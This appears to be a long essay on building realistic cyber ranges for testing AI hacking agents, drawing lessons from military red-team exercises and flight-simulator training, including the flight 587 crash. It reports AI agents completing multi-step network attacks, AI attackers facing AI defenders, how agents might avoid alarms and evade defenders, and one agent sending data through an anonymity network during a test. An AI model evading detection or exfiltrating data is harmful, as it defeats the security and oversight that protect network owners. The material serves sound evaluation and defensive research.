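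### Attackers who may break in but not disrupt

Millennium Challenge was one exercise with unusual politics, but the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has described similar restrictions in routine exercises over many years. The director's office checks whether military systems work in realistic conditions. It pays for red teams, groups of authorised attackers who imitate a foreign power and break into military networks during exercises. These exercises test the defenders, so restricting the attackers makes the defenders look better than they are.

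DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* reports that in fiscal 2013 red teams consistently broke into the networks but were seldom allowed to disrupt anything. Two years earlier, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered realistic cyber conditions in major exercises, to little effect. Federal News Network reported that by fiscal 2015 DOT&E was partly blaming the armed forces' weaknesses on commanders' continuing reluctance to include realistic cyber threats. Commanders had reason to be reluctant, because a serious cyberattack could spoil the other training that an exercise exists to provide, as DOT&E's fiscal 2021 report, *Cyber Assessment Program*, explains.

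This is a sensible choice for one exercise, but if it is repeated in every exercise, a staff that has never lost its communications to an attacker won't find out whether it can work without them. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, for fiscal 2019, warned that weak imitations of the threat could leave fighting forces and network owners with a "false sense of confidence". The 2021 report used the same phrase about the fighting forces and their leaders.

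The 2021 report also compared what the red teams could do with what intelligence agencies believed advanced adversaries could do. The most common shortfalls included too little time on the network, a limited set of tools and unrealistic rules of engagement (the agreed limits on what the attackers may do). An exercise usually lasted one or two weeks, whereas a patient attacker can spend months looking for a way in that avoids detection. DOT&E began funding red teams to stay longer on the networks of six commands, but it had so few operators that it called the work part-time.

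An AI agent on a cyber range usually has too little time as well, though the limit is in tokens rather than days. A short budget can stop the agent before it reaches the later steps of an attack. If the network has defenders, a short budget also makes the agent easier to detect, because an attacker has to spread its actions out to go unnoticed. A tester who adds defenders should therefore reconsider the budget at the same time.

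DOT&E also found distortions that favoured the attackers. Many of the 2013 exercises included only local network staff and left out the higher-level organisations that did most of the detection and response. DOT&E noted that the simulated threat had become more realistic but the simulated defence had not kept up. A red team's easy success in such an exercise is evidence about the local defences, but little evidence about the whole system. Most cyber ranges for AI agents now have the same imbalance, with a capable attacker and hardly any defence.

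The part of DOT&E's record most relevant to those ranges concerns the difference that good defenders make. After analysing exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2020, DOT&E concluded that red teams had difficulty degrading critical missions where well-trained people actively defended the network. The public report gives no figures for this finding. The finding also applies to networks built on "Zero Trust" principles, which protect each resource separately instead of relying on an outer boundary, so it doesn't separate the defenders' effect from the design's.

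The results for other years are less encouraging. In fiscal 2018, red teams found the networks harder to breach than before, but Edwards (2019) quotes DOT&E's estimate that the improvement was not outpacing potential adversaries (*DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*). DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, for fiscal 2023, covers nine of the large combatant commands and four services. Defenders stopped the red teams before they reached their objectives more often than in earlier years, but mostly at the perimeter. Red teams that got inside generally succeeded.

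Exercises had also become more realistic by then, particularly at the Indo-Pacific Command, which had started to treat them as rehearsals for its missions. Better defences make the red teams less successful and a stronger opponent makes them more so, so a change in their success between years does not by itself measure either. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* also describes using data from exercises to check models and simulations. Sandbox testers could similarly compare how often defenders notice an attack on a cyber range with how often military or company defenders notice one in an exercise.

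### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A test without an opponent can establish which attacks models find harder, as AISI's two ranges show. The 32-step attack on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, includes some reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system, has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but models found it harder to finish.

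In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI reported that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, but chance could easily produce that difference. The newer version's 3 completions of Cooling Tower in 10 attempts are better evidence of progress, because no earlier model had completed that range.

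AISI's ranges had no active defenders, meaning people or systems that watch a network during an attack and respond to it. The ranges also lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and an agent was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the ranges were easier targets than many real networks. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

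AISI had expected this. In a February 2025 talk, Ghanem described defensive tools as part of its approach to building ranges, and by May 2026 it was adding active defences to them. Tests on Zero Energy, the harder network that came later, still did not show whether an agent could evade a capable security team.

If alarms carry no penalty, an agent has less reason to avoid them, which can change its behavior as well as its final score. Van Riper's Red force knew that Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so it sent its most sensitive orders by courier and launched aircraft with signal lights. If nobody had been listening, Red would probably have used the radio, and an observer might have concluded that it had no other way to communicate. Similarly, an agent on a passive range, where nothing responds to it, has little reason to be quiet and may scan every machine at once because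 that is quick. A tester who assumes that each alarm in such a run would have led to the agent's capture may underrate an agent that could have worked quietly.

RAND reached the same conclusion about passive tests from other results. In an earlier study, people with and without technical training tried hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. They had eight hours and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Its instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only when a process hung.

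They argue that such challenges are close to useless for telling strong models apart, and that relevant tests will probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that testing only attack leaves out any help AI gives the defence. They acknowledge that a test with live opponents is more complicated and expensive to build, and that its result depends on how good the defenders are.

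### Ranges where something fights back

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran such a test in April 2026, adding AI defenders to networks that an AI attacker had already faced without opposition. The attacker received an entry point and a set of objectives but no script. The defenders could monitor the network, change its settings to make it more secure and respond to intrusions during the attack. The researchers tried one defender at a bottleneck, an independent defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of all the machines.

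| Network | Attacker alone | Attacker with an AI defender present |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags | No flags against the most effective defence |
| 30 machines | All flags | No flags against the most effective defence |
| Military intelligence scenario, 16 machines | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network, large model defending | 11 of 13 machines | 45% fewer machines, with progress three times slower |
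| Company network, small model defending | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 machines |

The results in the table rule out any fixed discount for the absence of defenders, because the same kind of attacker lost everything on some networks and nothing on another. On the company network, the small model detected the attacker ten times faster than the large one did, but its later mistakes made the early warning worthless.

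The defender's complete victories may understate what the attacker could do to an ordinary company with a security team. In the 60-minute sessions on the 6- and 30-machine networks, the larger model finished its first round of security improvements in 4 to 15 minutes. A defender with full control of every machine can close the planted holes before the attacker reaches them, but few companies would find and fix their weaknesses in the first 15 minutes of an attack. The results also don't measure how well the attacker could evade people watching a network that nobody has just repaired.

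The time limit has a similar effect. If a defender slows an attacker to a third of its speed, a 30-minute attack takes 90 minutes. In a 60-minute session, that counts as a complete failure, although a real attacker could carry on. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had no such limit on the company network, where the defender delayed the attacker and reduced the loss. A designer can distinguish delay from defeat by letting some runs continue until the defender expels the attacker or the attacker stops making progress.

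In the military scenario, the researchers say the network's existing protections sustained the defence when the smaller model was in charge. A test that compares a bare network with one that has both protections and a defender cannot show which of the two stopped the attack. DOT&E's finding about trained defenders has the same flaw. Separating the two effects requires running the test on the protected network with no defender and on the bare network with one.

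Designers also choose how quickly an AI defender responds. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defender built for ranges with real industrial controllers, where an attack has physical effects. One part takes prepared actions within a guaranteed time, while another reasons more slowly and keeps track of earlier alarms. A range would favor attackers who can stay below the alarm threshold if it had only the fast part, and attackers who move quickly if it had only the slow one. Either range could give a misleading result for a company that has automatic blocking during the day and an analyst on call at night.

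AI defenders also make it harder to track attackers' progress over time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count it as an advantage that attackers and defenders can both improve as models do, so that the range never becomes too easy. That keeps a contest interesting, but an attacker's success rate that stays at 40% for two years could mean either that models have stopped improving or that attack and defence have improved together. In the second case, the danger to a hospital whose defences have not changed would have grown. A tester who wants to track what attackers can do should keep one version of the defender fixed, and can run an up-to-date defender beside it to study the balance between the two sides.

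The defender should also be free to choose its own methods. Millennium Challenge's controllers wrote scripts in which Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones that Blue could intercept after Blue bombed its communications. Red had no such plan, and it took detailed briefings to persuade the controllers of this. A designer can make the same mistake by programming a defender to look for the attacks the designer expects. The agent may then pass by doing something that the script did not cover but a person would have noticed. Running some of the tests with human defenders would show whether this happens.

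### Which targets a passive range misjudges

The lack of active defence in a passive range overstates an agent's capability only against targets where a person or automated system would notice the attack and stop it in time. For a small firm that nobody monitors, any overstatement must come from something else, such as planted flaws or a generous starting position.

Many organisations fall in between, because they own security products but respond to them badly. AISI saw a small example in its own systems when it let AI agents search for weaknesses in a copy of its working environment. The more basic of its commercial alerting systems flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. AISI's security monitoring did catch an agent sending data through an anonymity network during a test in July 2026. A company that relied only on the more basic kind of system would have been close to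 undefended, however much it spent on security.

DOT&E's results for 2023 suggest that the middle group may be large. Those networks belonged to major military commands, and red teams still generally succeeded once they were inside. AISI's ranges also start the agent inside. So for an organisation that concentrates its defences at the perimeter, the lack of defenders on the range may distort the score for the later steps less than one would expect. Treating that score as the chance of a successful attack from outside would be a larger error. But DOT&E's evidence comes from human attackers, and an AI agent may be easier or harder to detect than they were.

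A passive range can greatly overstate an agent's success rate against a network with a competent team watching the interior, even if the team misses most of what happens. Let *p* be the success rate on a passive range, *n* the number of steps in the attack and *d* the chance that defenders notice and expel the agent at any one step. If the steps are independent and the agent doesn't change its behaviour, its success rate against the defenders is *p*(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and six successes in ten attempts give *p* = 0.6. With a 2% chance of expulsion at each step, the success rate falls from 60% to about 31%, and with a 5% chance it falls to about 12%. On Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, a 5% chance reduces the success rate only from 30% to about 21%.

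Both assumptions may be wrong. One alarm may make the defenders more alert for the rest of the attack, and an agent that knows about the defenders may find a quieter or shorter route. The calculation is still useful because it shows how strongly the answer depends on *d*, which a passive range cannot measure.

A tester who can't afford live defenders can still estimate upper and lower limits for a firm's exposure. The tester installs the monitoring tools that the target in the claim would have, tells the agent that setting off an alarm ends the run, and ends the run when it does. This rule is harsher on the agent than a real firm that depends on those tools would be, because security staff overlook some alarms and respond late to others. The passive score, from a run without defenders, is too lenient. The firm's real exposure should lie between the two scores, provided that no other feature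 of the range distorts the result and the agent's budget leaves it time to be careful. If the tools raise no alarm, the scores will match, and the passive range was a fair test of that firm. If the scores are far apart, the result depends on the people who answer the alarms, and it is worth paying for live defenders.

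## Choosing which features of the real system to reproduce

Real networks have defenders, firewalls, old Windows machines and thousands of files that are useless to an intruder. Reproducing all of this in a cyber range takes skilled work, and Ghanem suspects that good ranges are scarce partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. So a designer has to leave most of the real system out. Builders of flight simulators also have to choose which features to reproduce, and aviation researchers have checked some of the results by putting simulator-trained pilots into real aircraft.

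### Looking right and responding right

Flight trainers distinguish physical fidelity from functional fidelity. Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the look, sound and feel of the aircraft. Functional fidelity is how closely it matches the aircraft's response to the pilot's actions. A plywood cockpit with every switch in the right place has only physical fidelity, while a desktop program with accurate equations of flight has mainly functional fidelity.

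The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much airlines may rely on simulators. Its older rules let airlines use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft but not to replace it. According to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), the agency began in 1980 to let airlines do up to 100% of the required training and testing in a simulator, depending on the simulator's qualification level.

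The FAA's rule for qualifying flight simulators includes a long list of objective tests. In these tests, the simulator receives the control inputs that a pilot made in the real aircraft, and an evaluator checks that its response matches the flight-test recording within a stated tolerance. The rule also includes a sample "validation data roadmap", which shows where the comparison data come from.

Passing these tests shows only that a simulator matches the aircraft in the conditions they cover. The older qualification covered normal flight, so it left full stalls unchecked. FAA (2022), the rule that extended qualification to full stalls, covers the range over which a simulator's aerodynamic model is valid and the use of flight-test data to check it. A simulator that does not meet the new standard may still be used to teach the approach to a stall.

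Manufacturers often lack flight-test data for stalls. Ranaudo describes how one firm instead used existing engineering data to build a stall model representative of the aircraft type. Test pilots and airline pilots compared it with the original simulator and with a model based on experimental data for the aircraft. They disagreed about how the aircraft should shake and roll, but agreed that the method was feasible where flight data were impractical. Aviation therefore also relies on expert opinion where measurements are missing, but a regulator has marked where the measurements end, which is not the case for most sandbox tests.

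### Hours saved in the aircraft

Matching the aircraft's responses doesn't guarantee that practice in the simulator is useful. Trainers can measure that with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

(control group's aircraft hours − simulator group's aircraft hours) / simulator hours

Suppose pilots with no simulator practice need 10 hours in the aircraft to reach a standard, and pilots who first spend 5 hours in a simulator need 7.5. The ratio is (10 − 7.5) / 5 = 0.5, so each simulator hour replaces half an hour of flying. The simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than half as much as an hour in the aircraft. A negative ratio would mean that simulator practice made pilots slower to learn.

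The ratio also depends on how much simulator practice the pilots had. If 10 simulator hours cut the flying to 7 hours, the ratio falls to 0.3. The second 5 hours save only half an hour of flying, so the ratio for the extra practice is 0.1.

How closely the simulator resembles the aircraft does not enter the formula at all. A sandbox designer can borrow that attitude, though not the formula itself, because an agent with fixed parameters doesn't carry practice from one run to the next. For a sandbox, the useful quantity is how much closer a feature brings the score to the real success rate:

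|*p*<sub>without</sub> − *p*<sub>real</sub>| − |*p*<sub>with</sub> − *p*<sub>real</sub>|

Suppose adding decoy machines lowers an agent's score from 60% to 50%. However realistic the decoys are, they make the test 10 percentage points more accurate if the real success rate is 40%, but 10 points less accurate if it is 70%. Testers seldom know the real rate, but they can measure how much each feature changes the score. They can then at least identify which features change it enough to justify debating whether they move it toward or away from the real rate.

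### A centrifuge against a desktop computer

An FAA-funded experiment shows that it can be hard to benefit from extra realism. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training* (Leland, Rogers and colleagues, 2009) compared two ways of teaching pilots to recover from an upset. One used Microsoft Flight Simulator on desktop computers. The other added a cockpit on the arm of a centrifuge, which can produce sustained g-forces, as very few ground simulators can. Two of the four researchers worked for the centrifuge's manufacturer.

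The participants were flight students without aerobatic experience. A control group had no upset training. Two other groups each had 10 hours of classroom teaching, then one had 10 hours on the desktop program and the other was to have 5 hours on the desktop program and 5 in the centrifuge. Each pilot then flew in a small aerobatic aeroplane and closed their eyes while a safety pilot put the aeroplane into an upset. On a signal, they opened their eyes and tried to return to level flight while losing as little altitude as possible.

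| Upset | Control group | Desktop group | Centrifuge group | Best recovery in safety pilots' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 728 ft | 565 ft | 600 ft | 220 ft |
| Nose high, upright | 340 ft | 331 ft | 213 ft | gain of 50 ft |
| Nose low, inverted | 1,069 ft | 949 ft | 885 ft | 350 ft |
| Nose high, inverted | 465 ft | 382 ft | 368 ft | gain of 30 ft |

The figures for the three groups are average altitude losses. The desktop group lost significantly less altitude than the control group in both nose-low upsets, and the centrifuge group lost significantly less than the control group in every upset except the last. The two trained groups differed significantly in altitude loss only in the nose-high upright upset, and that difference disappeared under a stricter analysis. The researchers had expected centrifuge training to be clearly better, but concluded that the differences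 were minimal.

The comparison wasn't fair, though, because motion sickness and scheduling problems cut the centrifuge training to an average of 2.5 hours. Some of those pilots also waited as long as four weeks for their test flight, whereas the desktop group flew within two weeks of finishing. Leland and colleagues think a gentler schedule would have produced better results. Still, the sickness was a drawback of the realism itself, since it came from the forces that the centrifuge was there to reproduce.

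Werfelman (2009) concluded from the study, in a magazine article titled *Topsy Turvy*, that there is no substitute for aerobatic training. The experiment can't show this, because it had no aerobatic-trained group. The last column of the table gives the smallest losses observed while the safety pilots were training. Simulator training closed between 2% and 33% of the gap between the control group's average and those recoveries. This makes the trained students look poor, but it compares the average student with the best single recovery.

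Earlier evidence on aerobatic experience is also inconclusive. In a NASA study, Gawron put five groups of airline pilots with different amounts of upset training and aerobatic experience through eight upsets and found no significant difference between the groups. Each group had only eight pilots, according to Calspan, whose research aircraft she used, so she could have missed any advantage that wasn't very large.

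### Where extra realism fails to pay, and where it is essential

Better teaching may have helped the desktop-trained pilots more than better equipment would have. In the first phase of the project, Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009) found in *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* that these pilots beat untrained ones on six of nine measures but lost just as much altitude. The researchers then improved the teaching but kept the same desktop program, and the next group lost significantly less altitude than the untrained pilots in two of the four upsets. The test aircraft also changed between the phases, so the teaching may not explain the whole improvement. The trained pilots also took classroom lessons, so neither phase shows how much the simulator itself contributed.

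Rogers and colleagues also describe a study by Roessingh in which two groups trained on desktop flight simulators, one with a more realistic stick, pedals and throttle. After five hours of aerobatic lessons in a real aircraft, neither group flew significantly better than pilots who had never used the simulator. The lessons in the aircraft may have hidden any earlier benefit from the simulator.

Realism can even introduce a new error. A centrifuge reproduces the g-forces of an aircraft upset, but its arm is so short that a pilot who turns their head while it spins also feels a false, strongly disorienting sensation.

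These results support spending less on realism only when the missing feature has little to do with the task. In the research by NASA and Calspan, pilots attempted 13 upset-related tasks in both a ground cockpit and a specially modified Learjet. The two ran essentially the same simulation model and differed only in their motion and visual cues. The model was adequate, but only the Learjet could bring pilots to a satisfactory standard, because they needed to feel the aircraft move.

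The case for cheap simulators also depends on later training to cover what they leave out. A trainee can learn throttle settings on a desktop simulator and learn the feel of an upset later, in an aircraft. A sandbox score goes to someone who must decide whether to release a model, with no later stage to make up for what the test left out.

### Building a network for an agent that reads

An agent that works through text doesn't see the hardware, but it reads machine names, documents and error messages. These are part of how the network looks, and the agent also uses them to decide what to do next, so a designer can't ignore appearance. Functional fidelity is easier to define, since a command should have the same effect on the range as on the real machine.

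Ghanem describes capture-the-flag challenges as mostly Linux servers on a flat network, where each machine can see all the others and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Rather than extend that design, AISI runs complete virtual machines on its own physical servers, which lets it include Windows, put firewalls between parts of the network and install unpatched commercial software. An agent then has to work out which machines it can reach from each part of the network.

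Ghanem also wants the contents of the machines to fit together. For example, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is arranged. Tools that assemble ranges automatically from a stock of vulnerabilities have trouble producing such clues. Without them, a range gives no advantage to an agent that reads carefully, and could understate what that agent would do in a company with many misfiled documents.

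Ghanem finds that ranges built to train people are a poor fit for AI agents. They often exist to demonstrate one vulnerability, so they offer few choices and little to confuse the player. Designers of hacking contests also leave out tedious searching because it bores human players. A model doesn't get bored, so this omission may remove the work in which it has an advantage over a human attacker.

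*AgentCyberRange* follows similar principles. Its eight simulated company networks contain 156 internal machines arranged in several layers. Some of the services have no vulnerability, and some networks include honeypots, decoys that expose an intruder who touches them. A separate set of tasks uses 15 real web applications with 110 known or planted flaws. Because the software is real, it also had flaws that were not on the list, and the agents found some of them, including a previously unknown one in the program ComfyUI. A tester who counts only the listed flaws will therefore underestimate an agent that finds others.

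### Simulated customers and real ones

Researchers have studied simulated people more closely than any feature of a network. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' orders or bookings. Each team kept the agent and tasks the same but replaced the simulated customer with a person, which is the kind of comparison a designer needs.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers also wrote differently from people. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

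Yet the simulator that sounded most human, Qwen3-235B, was not visibly better at reproducing the agent's success rates with people than GPT-4o, which sounded much less human. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to people's communication style, Qwen3-235B scored 60.8 and GPT-4o scored 31.5, while groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. The agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by 9.6 percentage points on average across levels of difficulty, the smallest error among the 16 simulators in the main comparison. The error for Qwen3-235B was 11.7 points. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so GPT-4o may not be the better predictor.

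Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator more human by giving GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings. In a test on 50 tasks, which they call a small initial experiment, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its error in predicting success rose from 18 to 29 points. Lower agent scores don't prove that a simulator is realistic. The agent did worse with four models trained specially to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, and the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions for the role.

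Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. They also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was to blame in 49% of failures and the customer alone in 40%. With people, the agent was to blame in 24% and the customer in 62%. A developer who relied on the simulated failures would put too much effort into the agent's execution and too little into helping it cope with confused or incomplete requests.

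Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite, success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They took this as a sign that results are sensitive to the customer's instructions, but chance could account for much of it. Each task had only five runs, so repeating the test unchanged would be expected to move seven or eight tasks to a different level, assuming the observed success rates were the true ones.

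A simulation can also be more realistic for some people than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated customers predicted the second group's results much less accurately. Simulating employees for a phishing test raises the same problem, so the designer should base them on the staff in the threat model rather than on the language model's defaults.

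The rule for deciding success also needs checking. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench had marked as failures were successful. Customers can be wrong about whether a refund went through, but a disagreement that large makes it unclear what the score measures. On cyber ranges, Ghanem prefers to check for the effect an attacker wants, such as a change in an emulated industrial controller, rather than for a hidden string.

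### Finding out which features matter

Researchers have varied only some features of cyber ranges one at a time. *AgentCyberRange* varied the information in the instructions. GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's programming agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks when given only the target's address and 33.0% when given more concrete hints. On the internal networks, hints raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. A few sentences of instructions can therefore affect results as much as a lot of engineering. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues varied the defender, and Anthropic's engineers varied the memory limit on programming tasks.

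The evidence is much thinner for network size, background noise and decoys. Agents triggered the honeypots in *AgentCyberRange*, but the networks with honeypots also differ from the others in other ways, so comparing their scores can't isolate the honeypots' effect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker, facing no defender, captured every flag on networks of both 6 and 30 machines, so its scores can't show whether the larger network was harder.

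Cost is one likely reason for the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 60% to 40%, a tester needs about 100 runs with the feature and 100 without. These 200 runs would cost roughly $34,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. To avoid multiplying that cost by testing five features separately, a tester can switch each feature on in a different, balanced half of the same 200 runs. Every run then counts towards all five comparisons, as long as the features don't interact strongly. Counting completed steps instead of full successes may further reduce the number of runs needed.

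A rough calculation can help testers decide what to improve first. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) treats a test's validity as at most the product of the validity of its tasks, simulation and scoring. If these retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole test retains at most 42%. A perfect simulation would raise this only to 52.5%, whereas perfect tasks would raise it to 60%. Caban offers the formula as a heuristic, and nobody has a reliable way to measure all three numbers. It also ignores errors that cancel out, as some did in Seshadri and colleagues' averages. In practice, it is a reason not to perfect the simulated network while the tasks or the scoring remain worse.

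Designers could also adopt a version of the FAA's objective tests. To check whether a range responds as a hospital's network does, an engineer can, with the owner's permission, run a fixed list of harmless commands on both, without releasing an agent on the real network. The engineer then compares the outputs, delays and error messages against tolerances set beforehand. For simulated people, Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which real people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and both easy and hard cases. The tester can then publish the conditions that the checks covered. If they covered only Windows office machines, an agent could score highly on the range's simulated factory controllers without any measurements to show that those controllers respond like real ones. Old flight simulators similarly lacked measurements to show that they responded like real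 aircraft in a full stall.

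## Finding habits that work only in the simulator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) suspected that one of American Airlines' simulator exercises had helped cause the crash of the airline's flight 587. The board's report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), defines negative training as training that leaves people performing worse in operation than they would have with no training.

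The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York on 12 November 2001 behind a Japan Air Lines 747. It twice hit the 747's wake, the turbulent air behind it. The second time, the Airbus was banked 23° to the left, and the wake would have rolled it only about 10° further if nobody had touched the controls. The first officer turned the control wheel rapidly to the right and pressed the right pedal for the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the nose from side to side. He then alternated between full left and full right pedal. Within seconds the load on the fin was about twice the maximum its designers expected in service, and the fin broke off. All 260 people on board died, according to FlightGlobal's *Safety board calls on FAA to review system sensitivity*.

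The first officer's pedal movements broke the fin, not the wake. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would have steadied itself if he had stopped moving the pedals at any time before the fin separated.

### An exercise with the controls switched off

The first officer had trained in the airline's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, which taught pilots to recover from upsets. In one exercise, the instructor told the crew they were taking off behind a heavy jet and gave the usual warning about its wake. The simulator added light turbulence during the climb. The instructor then pressed a button, and the simulated aircraft rolled about 10° one way and then immediately past 90° the other way.

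During that second roll, the simulator's rudder and the wing surfaces that control roll had no effect until the bank reached 50° or 10 seconds had passed. Control then returned over 1.3 seconds, while momentum kept the aircraft rolling. American had programmed the delay so that pilots would reach an extreme bank and practise recovering from it. Pilots didn't know about the delay, and their instructors told them to react quickly.

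The exercise differed from real flight in at least four ways, including the size of the upset and the unresponsive controls. Pilots of large aircraft who reported wake encounters between 1988 and 1999 usually estimated a bank of 30° or less, and none estimated more than 60°. A real A300 also responds to the wheel immediately.

The pedals also moved too far in the simulator. At 240 knots they should stop after 7.9° of travel, but investigators could push them between 10.3° and 18.9° because the software modelled the control cables as too stretchy. In the aircraft at that speed, full rudder takes only about 30% as much pedal movement as on the ground. A pilot who did not know this could apply full rudder and believe he had applied a third of it. Ivey told the board in *Operational Factors* that the simulator also gave no feedback about g-forces, so a pilot could not feel the sideways load that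 heavy rudder produces.

In December 2002, six pilots from the investigation flew the exercise six times each. On four of those attempts they followed set methods, ranging from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104° and 107° for every method. They flew the methods in the same order, so practice may have hidden a small difference. But on this evidence, the exercise gave pilots almost no reason to use the rudder gently rather than violently, although violent use could destroy the aircraft.

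A sandbox designer can run the same check before testing any agent, by scripting one attacker that works carefully and another that does something reckless, such as trying thousands of passwords on every machine. If both get the same score on a range that is supposed to have working defences, success on that range doesn't show whether an agent is careful enough to get past them. If developers also train agents on the range, the training won't reward them for being careful.

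### How firmly the investigators blamed the exercise

The NTSB found only that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to have an exaggerated view of wakes, to associate them with aggressive recoveries, and to develop ways of using the controls whose effects would surprise him in flight. The board was more definite that the airline's classroom course had encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll. It named the first officer's excessive rudder inputs as the probable cause, and the A300-600's rudder design and elements of the training programme as contributing factors.

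Some evidence links the programme to the first officer's flying. A captain who had flown a Boeing 727 with him in 1997 recalled that he responded to a minor wake with rapid, alternating, full rudder inputs. When the captain questioned this, the first officer insisted that the programme had taught him to do it. Carmody, a board member who thought the final report played down the training, added that the staff had found no instance of him using the rudder unusually before the course.

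This makes the programme a plausible influence, but it doesn't show that the habit came from the simulator. The first officer took the classroom course in March 1997 and had his first simulator session in November, so he may have picked up the habit in the classroom. He may also have had it before the course, since the absence of earlier reports is weak evidence that he didn't. Other pilots used the rudder too, in 11 of a set of 33 reported upsets, most of them caused by wakes.

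Carmody also argued that the rudder system had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours until a pilot from the programme flew it. The board's own table of overloaded tail fins contradicts her, because it includes two cases from before American started its programme in 1996. One involved an A300-600 in 1989, and the other an A310, which has a similar system, in 1991. In both cases the crew had made alternating rudder inputs and the load had exceeded the expected maximum, by 11% and 55%.

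To show negative training in the board's sense, researchers would have to compare pilots who had done the exercise with similar pilots who had not, and find that the trained group did worse in a realistic wake, a negative result on the transfer measures described earlier. Nobody reported such a comparison for this exercise. One accident among American's more than 12,000 pilots cannot show how the exercise affected the average pilot.

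### The airline's defence

Four days after the crash, American Airlines sent the investigators *Excerpts from the AAMP Flight Training Course Material* (2001), which explains that the programme followed a review of accidents around the world, many of which better training might have prevented. Few airline pilots had practised recovering a large jet from an upset. Flight International's *American's upset training* adds that the airline had in mind a USAir Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 after a sudden roll, from which a suitably trained crew could in theory have recovered.

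The airline also denied that it taught pilots to use the rudder heavily. In 1997 it told the manufacturers that it did not advocate "rudder first" or "rudder only", and its training video warned that full rudder at the wrong moment would put the aircraft into a spin. According to Sobie, American said its instructors would not have taught the inputs made on flight 587. American and Airbus both had an obvious interest in where the blame fell. According to AVweb's *Airbus Accused Of Not Sharing Information*, American said that Airbus had known for 12 years that such rudder inputs could damage the fin and had not told anyone. FlightGlobal's *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident* reports that Airbus accused American's training programme of encouraging dangerously heavy use of the rudder.

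American had received warnings, however. In May 1997 one of its managing directors wrote that the programme contained "flawed aerodynamic theory" and that its simulators did not accurately reproduce how the aircraft behaved at high angles of attack, where the wing meets the air steeply. He thought the training very likely to give pilots false confidence. In August, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly called the programme excellent but said it emphasised the rudder too much.

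The airline's technical defence was that the manoeuvres stayed within the range of valid simulator data and that nobody had altered the manufacturers' aerodynamic tables. Even if the equations of flight were correct throughout, a pilot could still have learned the wrong lesson, because the exercise disconnected his controls from those equations while he was deciding what to do. A cyber range has the same weakness if every machine runs genuine software but a script undoes the agent's changes to keep the scenario on schedule.

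The exercise also used the wrong threat model for the A300. When American wrote the programme, more than half of its fleet were smaller aircraft that a wake might upset. Its manager of A300 standards testified that the airline had never expected an ordinary wake to upset its larger aircraft, yet its A300 pilots practised for such an upset.

### Rules for training outside normal flight

After the crash, American Airlines kept the recovery practice but removed the misleading introduction. The instructor now puts the simulator into an upset, freezes it, and discusses the situation with the pilot before the recovery begins, without mentioning a heavy jet ahead. The pilot still learns to recover from a steep bank, but is no longer taught that a wake caused it or that the controls stop responding.

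The NTSB suggested that simple devices without motion might be better for some of this teaching because they were less likely to introduce incorrect information. It also asked the FAA to provide guidance on designing upset courses that avoid negative training. The board had recommended compulsory upset training in October 1996, and eight years later it rated the FAA's response unacceptable.

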